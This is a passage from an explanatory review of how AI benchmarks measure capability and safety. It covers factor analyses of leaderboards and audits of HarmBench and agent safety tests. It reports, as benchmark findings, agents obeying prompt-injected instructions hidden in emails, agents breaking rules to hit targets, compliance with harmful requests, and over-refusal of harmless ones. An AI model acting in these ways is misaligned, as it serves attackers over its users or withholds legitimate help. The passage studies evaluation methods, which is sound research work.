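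Stewart and colleagues compared the three-ability version's log-loss of 0.258 with the 0.322 of a one-ability version that gives each item a minimum chance of passing. The ordinary one-ability version, which lacks this minimum, had a log-loss of 0.470, worse than the 0.330 of a simpler version that gives every item the same discrimination. This suggests that the ordinary version fitted the data poorly, and that using it for the comparison would have exaggerated the benefit of three abilities.

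### Why copyright items stand apart

Models' abilities on standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785. Copyright ability was less closely related to both (0.451 and 0.603). Stewart and colleagues attribute the difference to memorization. A model that never memorized a song can't reproduce its lyrics even if it doesn't refuse, while its answer to a request for a phishing email depends more on whether it refuses. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible.

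Copyright items make up a quarter of the benchmark, so models can get the same score by failing in different ways. One model could refuse all 298 standard and contextual requests but fail every copyright item. Another could pass every copyright item but comply with 100 of the 298 other requests. Both would score 75%, but only the second would help people with phishing and malware.

Even without the copyright items, the test did not quite measure a single attribute. Modelling separate abilities for standard and contextual requests lowered the log-loss on the remaining items from 0.293 to 0.278. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the improvement is small and the comparison used the ordinary one-ability version, which had performed badly on the full set.

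### Items that seemed to favour one developer

A second test concerned differential item functioning, which occurs when people or systems with equal ability have different chances of answering the same item correctly because they belong to different groups. In a school mathematics test, for example, a question that assumes knowledge of baseball could be harder for pupils from countries where hardly anyone plays it, even if they are just as good at mathematics. A difference between the groups' average scores is not enough to show differential item functioning, since one group may have more ability.

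Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the developers within each band, using a standard formula for each item:

odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of OpenAI models that passed and failed, C and D are the same numbers for Anthropic, and N is the total number of models. The formula adds up the three bands. If eight OpenAI models passed and two failed in a band, and two Anthropic models passed and three failed, the ratio for that band alone would be (8 × 3) / (2 × 2), or 6. A ratio of 1 means the developer made no difference.

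With so many items, some large ratios will arise by chance. The researchers simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which the developer had no effect and recorded the most extreme item in each set. They flagged a real item only if it was more extreme than 95% of these simulated extremes. They flagged 13 of the 398 items when they matched models on a single refusal ability, but only one when they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability.

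In an invented example, one developer's models are strict about harmful requests but often recite lyrics, and another's are the reverse. A model from each developer, with the same overall ability, are placed in the same band, although one does better on the harmful requests and the other on the lyrics. Many items then appear to favour one developer. Matching models on copyright ability instead removes the apparent unfairness from the copyright items, because the developers differ on the whole category and not on particular songs.

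The developers in this invented case really behave differently. The fall from 13 to 1 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse the same things, and Stewart and colleagues don't claim that it does. The separate abilities come from the same items they are used to check, so they can absorb a real difference between developers.

The fall in flagged items also looks less dramatic with a looser threshold. If each item is compared only with its own chance level, about 20 of the 398 should be flagged by luck. Scoring a single ability flagged 94 items, and scoring three separate abilities flagged 50 in total. Some differences between the developers evidently remain within the item types, although most are too small for the stricter test to flag. That test still flagged two cybercrime items when the researchers scored seven topics of harm separately.

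The pool of models is probably the audit's biggest weakness. Stewart and colleagues used the 81 models for which HELM had complete results rather than a random sample. Models from the same developer share training methods, so their results are not independent. The newest model dated from November 2025. The results also depend on HELM's two LLM judges and the strict rule for a pass, and HarmBench's original scoring might produce a different pattern.

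The statistical method adds some uncertainty. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable results about items and rankings when the models were few or unusually distributed. They tested four methods, including variational inference, which Stewart and colleagues used. This is a reason for caution about the 13 flagged items in particular. A simpler check supports the finding that one ability is too few, because the correlations between items also showed more than one common pattern.

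### A bias test that mostly tracks reasoning

Ai2 asked a similar question about 16 benchmarks at once. It analyzed the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions, from six benchmarks of general reasoning and ten of safety. The fitting procedure received no information about which questions were supposed to measure what. Two main dimensions emerged each time Ai2 repeated the analysis, and it named them general reasoning and safety. For five of the ten safety benchmarks, this table gives the strength of the correlation with each dimension, ignoring the sign:

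| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. In one item, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to answer from the evidence provided instead of assumptions about age. It also has to keep track of who did what, so a low score may come from weak reasoning as much as from prejudice. If a developer made its model generally smarter and the BBQ score improved, the developer would have little reason to think the model had become less biased in other situations.

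Models that reason better get lower scores on WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, because the benchmark rewards a model for not providing that knowledge. A model can therefore score well because it is ignorant. Rewarding ignorance may be reasonable, since an ignorant model can't help an attacker much, but it is a different quality from declining to help.

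WildJailbreak mostly measures what its makers intended. Of its 2,250 items, 2,000 are attempts to get harmful answers, and these are closely related to the safety dimension. The other 250 are harmless requests that check for over-refusal, and they are more closely related to general reasoning. The average mostly reflects the larger group, so a model that refuses too much could still score well. XSTest is split evenly between harmful and harmless requests, and its score is related to both dimensions about equally.

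Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright items were much less related to safety than the standard and contextual ones. This finding supports the audit by Stewart and colleagues, because Ai2 used a different set of models and fitted many benchmarks together. The models in Ai2's study are older, however, and none was released after March 2025.

The two dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks, as Ai2 acknowledges. Six reasoning tests and ten safety tests are likely to produce a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension, and another selection could produce different ones. The dimensions' names are also interpretations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who found several dimensions in a different set of safety benchmarks, warn that their own labels summarize patterns in the data and are not necessarily validated constructs. By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, researchers would still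 have to show that the attribute each label names exists and causes the answers.

Analyses like these need item-level results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* adds that the same data can show whether a score partly reflects the format of the questions or their presence in training data.

### Useful scores that mix several things

A credit score combines a borrower's payment history, debts and other information. It can predict who will repay a loan without measuring any single trait. Perhaps an AI score can be useful in the same way, in which case it might not matter that HarmBench mixes refusal with memorization.

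There is some evidence for this. The Epoch index predicted METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did, and that result holds whether or not capability is a single attribute. In Ai2's own tests, a benchmark's plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on randomly chosen new items. BenchMIRT was better at predicting individual answers and was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that assumed a model would do about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark.

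Salaudeen and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They criticize the view that a test is worthless if it fails to measure the construct its makers intended, since a poor measure of reasoning can still support a narrower claim. Stewart and colleagues likewise accept that a mixed score can rank models by overall safety well enough for some purposes, but they object to using it to conclude that one model is safer in a particular respect.

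But the claim that a score predicts something also needs evidence, and that evidence has to match how the score will be used. Ai2's new items came from the same benchmarks as the old ones, so the plain average's success on them doesn't show that it predicts how safely a model behaves with real users. Yu and colleagues found few safety benchmarks that link their scores to real-world outcomes. One exception is MEDFAIR, which connects measures of fairness in medical AI with established measures of clinical performance.

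A mixed score can also stop predicting a model's behavior once developers try to raise it. A company could improve its HarmBench result by training a model not to recite lyrics, without changing how the model responds to phishing requests. If earlier models that refused to recite lyrics also tended to refuse phishing requests, the higher score would wrongly suggest that the new model is more likely to refuse phishing requests too.

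Full validation takes a long time. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that researchers have been improving intelligence tests for over a century. A company that must choose a model this month can't wait for a settled theory of safety, but it can make a smaller claim, such as how often a model refused direct requests for harmful help in a given test. HarmBench's items are already labeled with the three types, so an evaluator with the item-level results could report three pass rates without running new tests.

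## Whether capability is one dimension or many

Splitting HarmBench's result into three pass rates helps because a model can do well on one type of item and badly on another. Similarly, a profile of capability is useful only if a model can be strong in one ability and weak in another. If every model that was better at mathematics was also better at coding and office work by a matching amount, a profile would add almost nothing to a single score. But a single score would leave out most of what a buyer wants to know if these abilities varied independently.

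Several researchers have used large tables of benchmark scores to study whether capability is one dimension or many. Most find one dominant dimension, but they disagree about where it comes from and how much it leaves out.

### How factor analysis works

The usual method, factor analysis, comes from research on human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. A factor is an unobserved quantity of this kind, estimated from many results. With one factor, the model is:

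score on test j = λ_j × F + e_j

F is the system's position on the factor. The loading, λ_j, is how strongly test j depends on the factor, and e_j is everything specific to that test, including random error. Researchers first rescale each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance, the average squared distance from the average, measures how much the systems' scores differ.

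Suppose three tests each correlate at 0.8 with the other two. Each has a variance of 1, so there is a total of 3 to explain. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance, accounts for 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, or 87%. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for only 1 out of 3, or 33%. For K tests that all correlate at r, the formula is:

share of variance = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

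A large first component therefore means little more than that the tests correlate strongly on average. It doesn't show why they do.

Principal component analysis uses all the variance in the scores, including variance specific to single tests, while factor analysis uses only the variance that tests share. The two methods can therefore give different percentages of variance explained for the same data. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis. They generate random tables of the same size as the data and keep a factor only if it explains more variance than the factor of the same rank does in at least 95% of the random tables.

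### Twelve benchmarks, two answers

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. Each row of the data is a configuration, meaning one model at one reasoning setting, and 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as banking customer service or tasks in a computer terminal. The other eight cover things like science questions, physics problems and long documents. Zhu wanted to know whether the work benchmarks measure something the others don't, and fixed four hypotheses before the analysis:

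| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The first factor has more than 50% of the common variance | Held: 74.5% |
| The first factor follows release date, and removing the date trend lowers its share by at least 15 points | First part held; second failed, with a drop of 14.9 points |
| Without the date trend, the work benchmarks form a factor of their own | Failed |
| Several factors predict a hidden work benchmark better than a single index does | Held with linear methods, reversed with tree-based ones |

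The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, equivalent to the variance of 9.53 of the 12 tests, while random data rarely exceeded 1.79. The second component accounted for only 0.91, less than random data can produce, so parallel analysis kept one factor. Zhu still extracted three factors to calculate the 74.5%, because a single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition.

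A curve fitted to release dates explains about half the variation in models' positions on the first factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu subtracted the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, a drop 0.1 points smaller than required. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the uncertainty matters more than the near miss. With one row per model instead of one per setting, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu doesn't treat the date trend as an error, because later models really are better.

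Parallel analysis also kept only one factor after the date adjustment, so the work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. In the three-factor version, all four work benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, but so did a hard coding benchmark and a test of factual knowledge, which makes it hard to interpret that factor as "economic ability".

For the prediction test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the work benchmarks, and three factors accounted for 80.8%. Zhu measured the gain by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between predicted and actual scores:

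gain = MSE(single index) − MSE(three factors)

The gain over the plain average, which is the "single index" here, was 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). This removes about a sixth of the error the average had left. Predictions improved clearly for three of the four work benchmarks, but the result for τ²-Bench was uncertain. The first factor alone predicted badly, accounting for only 11% of the variation.

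Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more (0.048 on average). The twelve benchmarks therefore seem to measure more than one dimension, but none specific to paid work. When predicting each work benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors, so the test can't show what the four add as a group.

The gain appeared with two linear methods, ridge regression and elastic net. With methods that combine many decision trees, three factors did worse than the average on all four work benchmarks, by 0.23 with random forests and 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu prefers the linear results because their errors were smaller and the tree methods may have had too few models to learn from. That is reasonable, but Zhu's plan had not specified a method, and the result depends on which one is used. The evidence for several dimensions is therefore weaker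 than the narrow interval suggests.

The shape of the scales may also contribute. Several benchmarks have many scores near zero, where a large difference in ability changes the score very little, so the relationship between ability and score is curved. A sum of several factors can approximate that curve even if the scores depend on only one ability. When Zhu rescaled the scores to straighten such curves, the first factor's share of common variance rose to 91.8%, but the prediction test used the scores without this rescaling.

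Parallel analysis and prediction can disagree without either being wrong. In a table of this size, another factor had to explain more than about one and a half tests' worth of variance to be distinguishable from chance, but a much smaller pattern can still improve predictions a little.

### Why a mixed pool strengthens the common factor

The strength of a common factor depends on which models are in the table. Imagine that a model's score on any test is its overall strength plus a specialty that varies from test to test. The correlation between two tests is then:

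correlation = s² / (s² + u²)

Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of overall strength among the models, and u is the spread of their specialties. If u stays at 5 points and only the pool changes, twelve tests would give these results:

| Spread of overall strength | Correlation between tests | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.94 | 95% |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 54% |
| 2 points | 0.14 | 21% |

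The specialties are equally large in all three pools, but they barely show when the models range from very weak to very strong, and they dominate when the models are similar in strength.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI warns that such correlations are higher when the models' release dates span a wide range. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

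Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much of the common factor is due to time. On five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and for 77% after he removed the time trend. All ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively. Time therefore explains only part of the common factor, and among models of the same age, those that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on the others. In human intelligence tests, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance.

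Krakauer also found a decline between shorter periods, from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months. He attributes it to developers specializing, for example in reasoning or code. But each period had only seven models with complete data, and parallel analysis never confirmed another factor.

Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks correlate negatively once he removes the first component, which he reads as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. Much of the negative correlation follows from arithmetic. If five tests depend equally on a component and someone subtracts it, the remainders must add up to zero for every model, so the average correlation has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science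 (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming exercises (0.53).

Models in a pool can differ in size as well as age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and parameter count accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

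That conclusion seems too strong. For years, a main way to make models more capable was to make them larger, so a real ability would also increase with size. In Kearns's tests, size alone predicted results on hidden tasks much less accurately than estimates based on the other tasks. His preferred model, which includes size, replaces the dominant factor with three that explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But a version without size gave almost the same split on the same rescaled scores, so the rescaling probably produced it. His model also predicted hidden tasks somewhat better than principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

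The correlation between two benchmarks can reverse when the set of models changes. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied an older six-benchmark leaderboard for open models. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (multistep reasoning) correlated at about +0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Differences in model size explain much of the contrast between the two groups, but controlling for size within the subset barely changed its correlation, so the choice of models and their training probably matter too.

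### One ability, or many that improve together

The number of factors a study reports also depends on its data and its rule for keeping factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment. It used a looser rule, which keeps factors that account for more variance than a single test, and a target of explaining 85% of the variance.

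| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |

Krakauer, Zhu and Kearns all used parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors larger than chance would produce. Chance produces much smaller factors in a sample of thousands of models, so Kearns could detect patterns that would be lost in a sample of 19 or 96. Because the number of factors found depends partly on sample size, none of these counts is the definitive number of abilities AI systems have.

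Even a single strong factor could have more than one explanation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

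The difference matters for predicting performance on new tasks. A high score on familiar tests is a good reason to expect success on an unfamiliar job in the deep world, but in the contingent world this holds only if the developer has also worked on that kind of job.

Epoch AI's evidence leans slightly towards the contingent world. In its 2025 analysis, the first component accounted for about half the variance, and a second was on the borderline of what chance could produce. Models that scored high on the second component did well at operating computers and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. This fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding, which is a reason to take the borderline result somewhat seriously. The pattern should not appear if training for one kind of work improved everything equally.

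A better test would use tasks that developers had no reason to train for and check whether the same models come out ahead. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three tests from human neuropsychology. In one, a model must find hidden tokens in a set of boxes without reopening boxes it has already ruled out. On image versions, the scores of ten models ranged from 0 to 1. GPT-5's score in one setting rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the image, although the text added no information about the boxes. The tests correlated positively with standard benchmarks, so the general factor extends beyond the usual tasks, but a strong model can still fail when the format changes.

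Creativity may also vary mostly along one dimension. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative domains. The factor remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This would fit a hierarchy of broad abilities that overlap without being identical, although controlling for reasoning doesn't remove everything that newer models have in common.

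### Choosing between models of similar strength

Buyers usually compare a few recent models with similar overall scores, rather than a 2023 model with a current one, and a common factor helps least in those close comparisons. In the example with 5-point specialties, if the specialties are normally distributed and independent between models, a model that is 20 points weaker overall would outscore the stronger one on only about 0.2% of tests, but a model that is 2 points weaker would do so on 39%.

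Maimon and colleagues describe two models with almost the same rating (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Yet the models had clearly different strengths on the eight factors. Likewise, the current rough tie between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Epoch index is not evidence that they are equally good at a given company's work.

Among close competitors, the top place can depend on the weights. Sha and Zhao measured how many separate signals a set of tests provides with this formula:

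effective dimensions = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

In this formula, λ is the variance each principal component accounts for. In the earlier example of three tests that correlate at 0.8, the components account for 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives 1.3 effective dimensions. Three unrelated tests would give 3. The six-benchmark leaderboard had only 1.7 effective dimensions, yet when Sha and Zhao drew random weights for the benchmarks, the leader changed in 38% of draws. When the weights stayed close to equal, it still changed in 12% of draws. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

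Sha and Zhao also sorted the models by overall score and repeated the calculation for groups of 500. The figure was 2.65 for the weakest group, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Models of similar overall strength therefore don't always have varied profiles. They suggest that the strongest models came from developers with different approaches to training, while those just below were mostly small improvements on one another. All the models were open and came from a leaderboard launched in 2024, so the exact pattern may not hold for today's leading systems.

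Some differences between close competitors are also noise. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement error, so it is unclear when a ranking reflects a real difference in capability. A lead is therefore stronger evidence of a real difference if it recurs on several tests of the same kind of work.

Defenders of the single score can fairly claim that it captures most of the differences among models across a wide range of capability. In Zhu's data, a plain average accounted for 77% of the variation on work benchmarks left out of that average, so a richer summary has limited room to do better. This doesn't show that one ability causes all the results, or that a small lead will carry over to a particular job. Critics can fairly claim that the remaining variation contains usable information, but not that anyone has established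 a definite list of separate abilities.

Zhu recommends that leaderboards keep publishing each benchmark's scores separately, and that buyers compare models from the same release period so that general progress doesn't drive the ranking. Someone introducing a new benchmark could also run both of Zhu's tests on it. If the benchmark forms no factor of its own, and several factors predict its scores no better than an average does, it is probably another measure of general progress.

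These studies mostly cover how well models complete tasks, so even a perfect general factor of capability would not show that the most capable model is also the safest.

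## Whether safety rankings change with what is measured

Safety tests mostly can't stand in for one another, according to three comparisons from 2026, so a buyer can't use just any available safety score. If safety were a single quality, any two good tests would rank the same models in roughly the same order. The most striking evidence that they don't comes from a comparison of twelve models, but it is weaker than it first appears.

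### Tests with the same label

The largest comparison is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), for which Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which scores mostly reflected whether a model had followed the answer format. They calculated the rank correlation of model scores for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

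Leaving summarization aside, capability tests of the same concept, such as two reasoning tests, correlated on average about as strongly as tests of different concepts, such as a reasoning test and a knowledge test. This fits the strong common factor in capability scores, but tests of the same concept should agree more if the labels are informative. Safety tests agreed much less, with an average correlation between tests of the same concept 0.29 lower than for capability. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Two benchmarks labeled as measures of bias can therefore rank models in unrelated orders.

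The gap was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 released later, so older, weaker models don't explain it.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the tests work. Racial-bias and gender-bias scores from the same benchmark ranked models much more similarly than gender-bias scores from two different benchmarks did. Desai and colleagues also found that sharing an LLM judge predicted agreement between two tests better than measuring the same concept did. The effects of concept and scoring method are difficult to separate in this second finding, because nearly all the refusal tests in the analysis used an LLM judge and none of the reasoning tests did.

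The study also tested whether individual benchmarks had the wrong label. For BBQ, the benchmark of social stereotypes, the calculation was:

relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with reasoning tests − average |ρ| with other bias tests

|ρ| is the size of the rank correlation, ignoring its sign. The result for BBQ accuracy was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so the benchmark behaves more like a reasoning test. This agrees with Ai2's correlations and with an earlier factor analysis of HELM results by Burnell and colleagues. Developers still rely on BBQ accuracy, which was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

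Another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, behaved more like a knowledge test. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as race, gender, age and education, and the test penalizes it if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may produce larger differences and so get a worse score.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety tests are bad. Desai and colleagues compare them to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. A doctor has to check both a baby's heart rate and breathing, even if one of them is normal.

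### Twelve models on four agent tests

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested twelve models on four benchmarks. In AgentHarm, a user asks the agent to carry out a harmful task. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a target that it can reach more easily by breaking ethical, legal or safety rules. The scores for six of the models run from 0 to 1, and higher is less safe:

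| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench, yet every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded.

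To measure overall agreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, a statistic for comparing more than two rankings. It starts by adding up each model's ranks across the tests:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of tests, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. Suppose two tests each rank three models 1, 2, 3. The rank totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S is 8 and W is 1. If the second test ranks them 3, 2, 1 instead, every total is 4, so S and W are both 0.

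Li and colleagues got a W of 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results. Unrelated rankings don't average zero on this scale. They average 1/m, which is 0.25 for four tests. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests makes this easier to see:

average rank correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With m = 4 and W = 0.10, the average correlation between the tests' rankings is −0.2, so the tests disagreed slightly more than unrelated tests usually would. About 94% of random rankings would give a higher W. This result is no evidence that the tests agree, but it is too weak to establish that they tend to reverse one another's rankings.

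The figure also rests on less information than it appears to, because one of the four tests, InjecAgent, barely ranks the models. No attack in that test succeeded against ten of the eleven models, and one in 50 succeeded against Grok. The figure also depends on how ties are handled. The rounded scores that Li and colleagues published give a W of about 0.19 if tied models share a rank and the formula includes the usual correction for ties.

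One benchmark, AgentDojo, accounts for most of the apparent contradiction. Without it, the same scores give a W of about 0.57, compared with an average of 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. But more than half of the spread behind that 0.57 comes from Grok alone, so the other three tests don't agree strongly either.

The AgentDojo results are also puzzling because three models that failed against every attack there resisted all 50 on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Li and colleagues attribute the perfect attack rates to capable agents following every instruction, including hidden ones, but this doesn't explain why the same agents ignored hidden instructions on InjecAgent. They also found that models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's settings, such as banking and travel, which makes random error an unlikely explanation. However, a set-up error that affected every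 setting would also produce similar rankings. These runs need to be repeated before anyone relies on a W of 0.10.

### A benchmark that "always unsafe" can beat

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on the same three benchmarks of harmful tasks and prompt injection, along with R-Judge. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each is unsafe. The headline measure is F1:

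F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records the model catches. In the version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7% of the records were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69.

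Five of the 21 models with valid results had a lower F1 than they would have had by giving every record the same answer, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, yet its F1 was only 0.70. Under balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on harmless and unsafe records, giving the same answer every time scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The ranking of models can therefore change with the metric, even if the test and every answer stay the same.

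The most useful lesson from the audit is that correlations based on a few models can mislead. With 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only +0.02 between clearing harmless records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm. With seven models it had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models that refused harmful tasks were also too suspicious of harmless behaviour. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The correlation between clearing harmless records and general knowledge also fell, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

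Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If two tests are unrelated and the models are independent, chance produces a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction with roughly these probabilities:

| Number of models | Chance of a correlation of 0.5 or stronger |
|---|---|
| 7 | 25% |
| 12 | 10% |
| 18 | 3% |
| 53 | less than 0.1% |

With only eleven or twelve models, Li and colleagues could easily have seen agreement or disagreement between two tests by luck, and the risk is higher because models from the same developer resemble one another. None of their six pairs of tests showed a reliable relationship after correcting for the six comparisons. The study of 56 benchmarks provides much stronger evidence because it has more models, averages over many pairs of tests and found the same gap in both halves of its sample.

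The safety tests still disagreed in the larger group of 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but judged only 4% of the harmless records on R-Judge safe. The disagreement is probably not due to a shortage of test items, since the two halves of each benchmark ranked the models in nearly the same order. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may score well because it can't do the task.

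As Wang and colleagues point out, there is no reason to expect tests of different risks to agree. An agent has to recognize a harmful request to refuse to help a fraudster, but to resist an injected instruction it has to notice that a sentence in an email didn't come from its user. Disagreement between the tests is a problem only if someone treats one of the scores as a measure of overall safety.

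Tests of the same behaviour can agree well. AgentHarm and a separate test that uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, both measure compliance with harmful requests. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the two. With 19 models the estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97), but it suggests that other tests disagree partly because they measure different behaviours.

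### Refusing too little and refusing too much

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests. Evaluators therefore also have to measure over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. XSTest, one of the first benchmarks for this, pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench later did the same on a larger scale.

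Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 open-weight models:

over-refusal rate = share of harmless prompts that the model refuses

harmful compliance rate = share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer

Five models show why one rate isn't enough. These are their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
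|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen and Llama are almost equal on harmful compliance, but Llama refused about one in nine harmless requests, such as one for help planning a website about free speech that would host debatable content. Airavata refused more harmless requests than any other model and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones, so a model that refuses often is not necessarily safe.

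Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. Other researchers found a much stronger relationship. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, models that did better on refusal tests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, with an average correlation of −0.42. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites an earlier study of 32 systems that found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal.

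The difference may partly come from what counts as a failure. Al Hasan and Biswas counted only answers with unsafe content, so a model could respond to a harmful request with harmless advice and pass. Many refusal tests would count the same response as a failure because the model didn't refuse. Their judges also disagreed more about harmful compliance than about over-refusal. The models differed too, and several had almost no harmful compliance, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures.

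Evaluators need both rates, whichever figure is closest to the truth for current models. If the rates are unrelated, one can't be used to predict the other, and if they are closely related, a high safety score is a reason to suspect that the model refuses too much.

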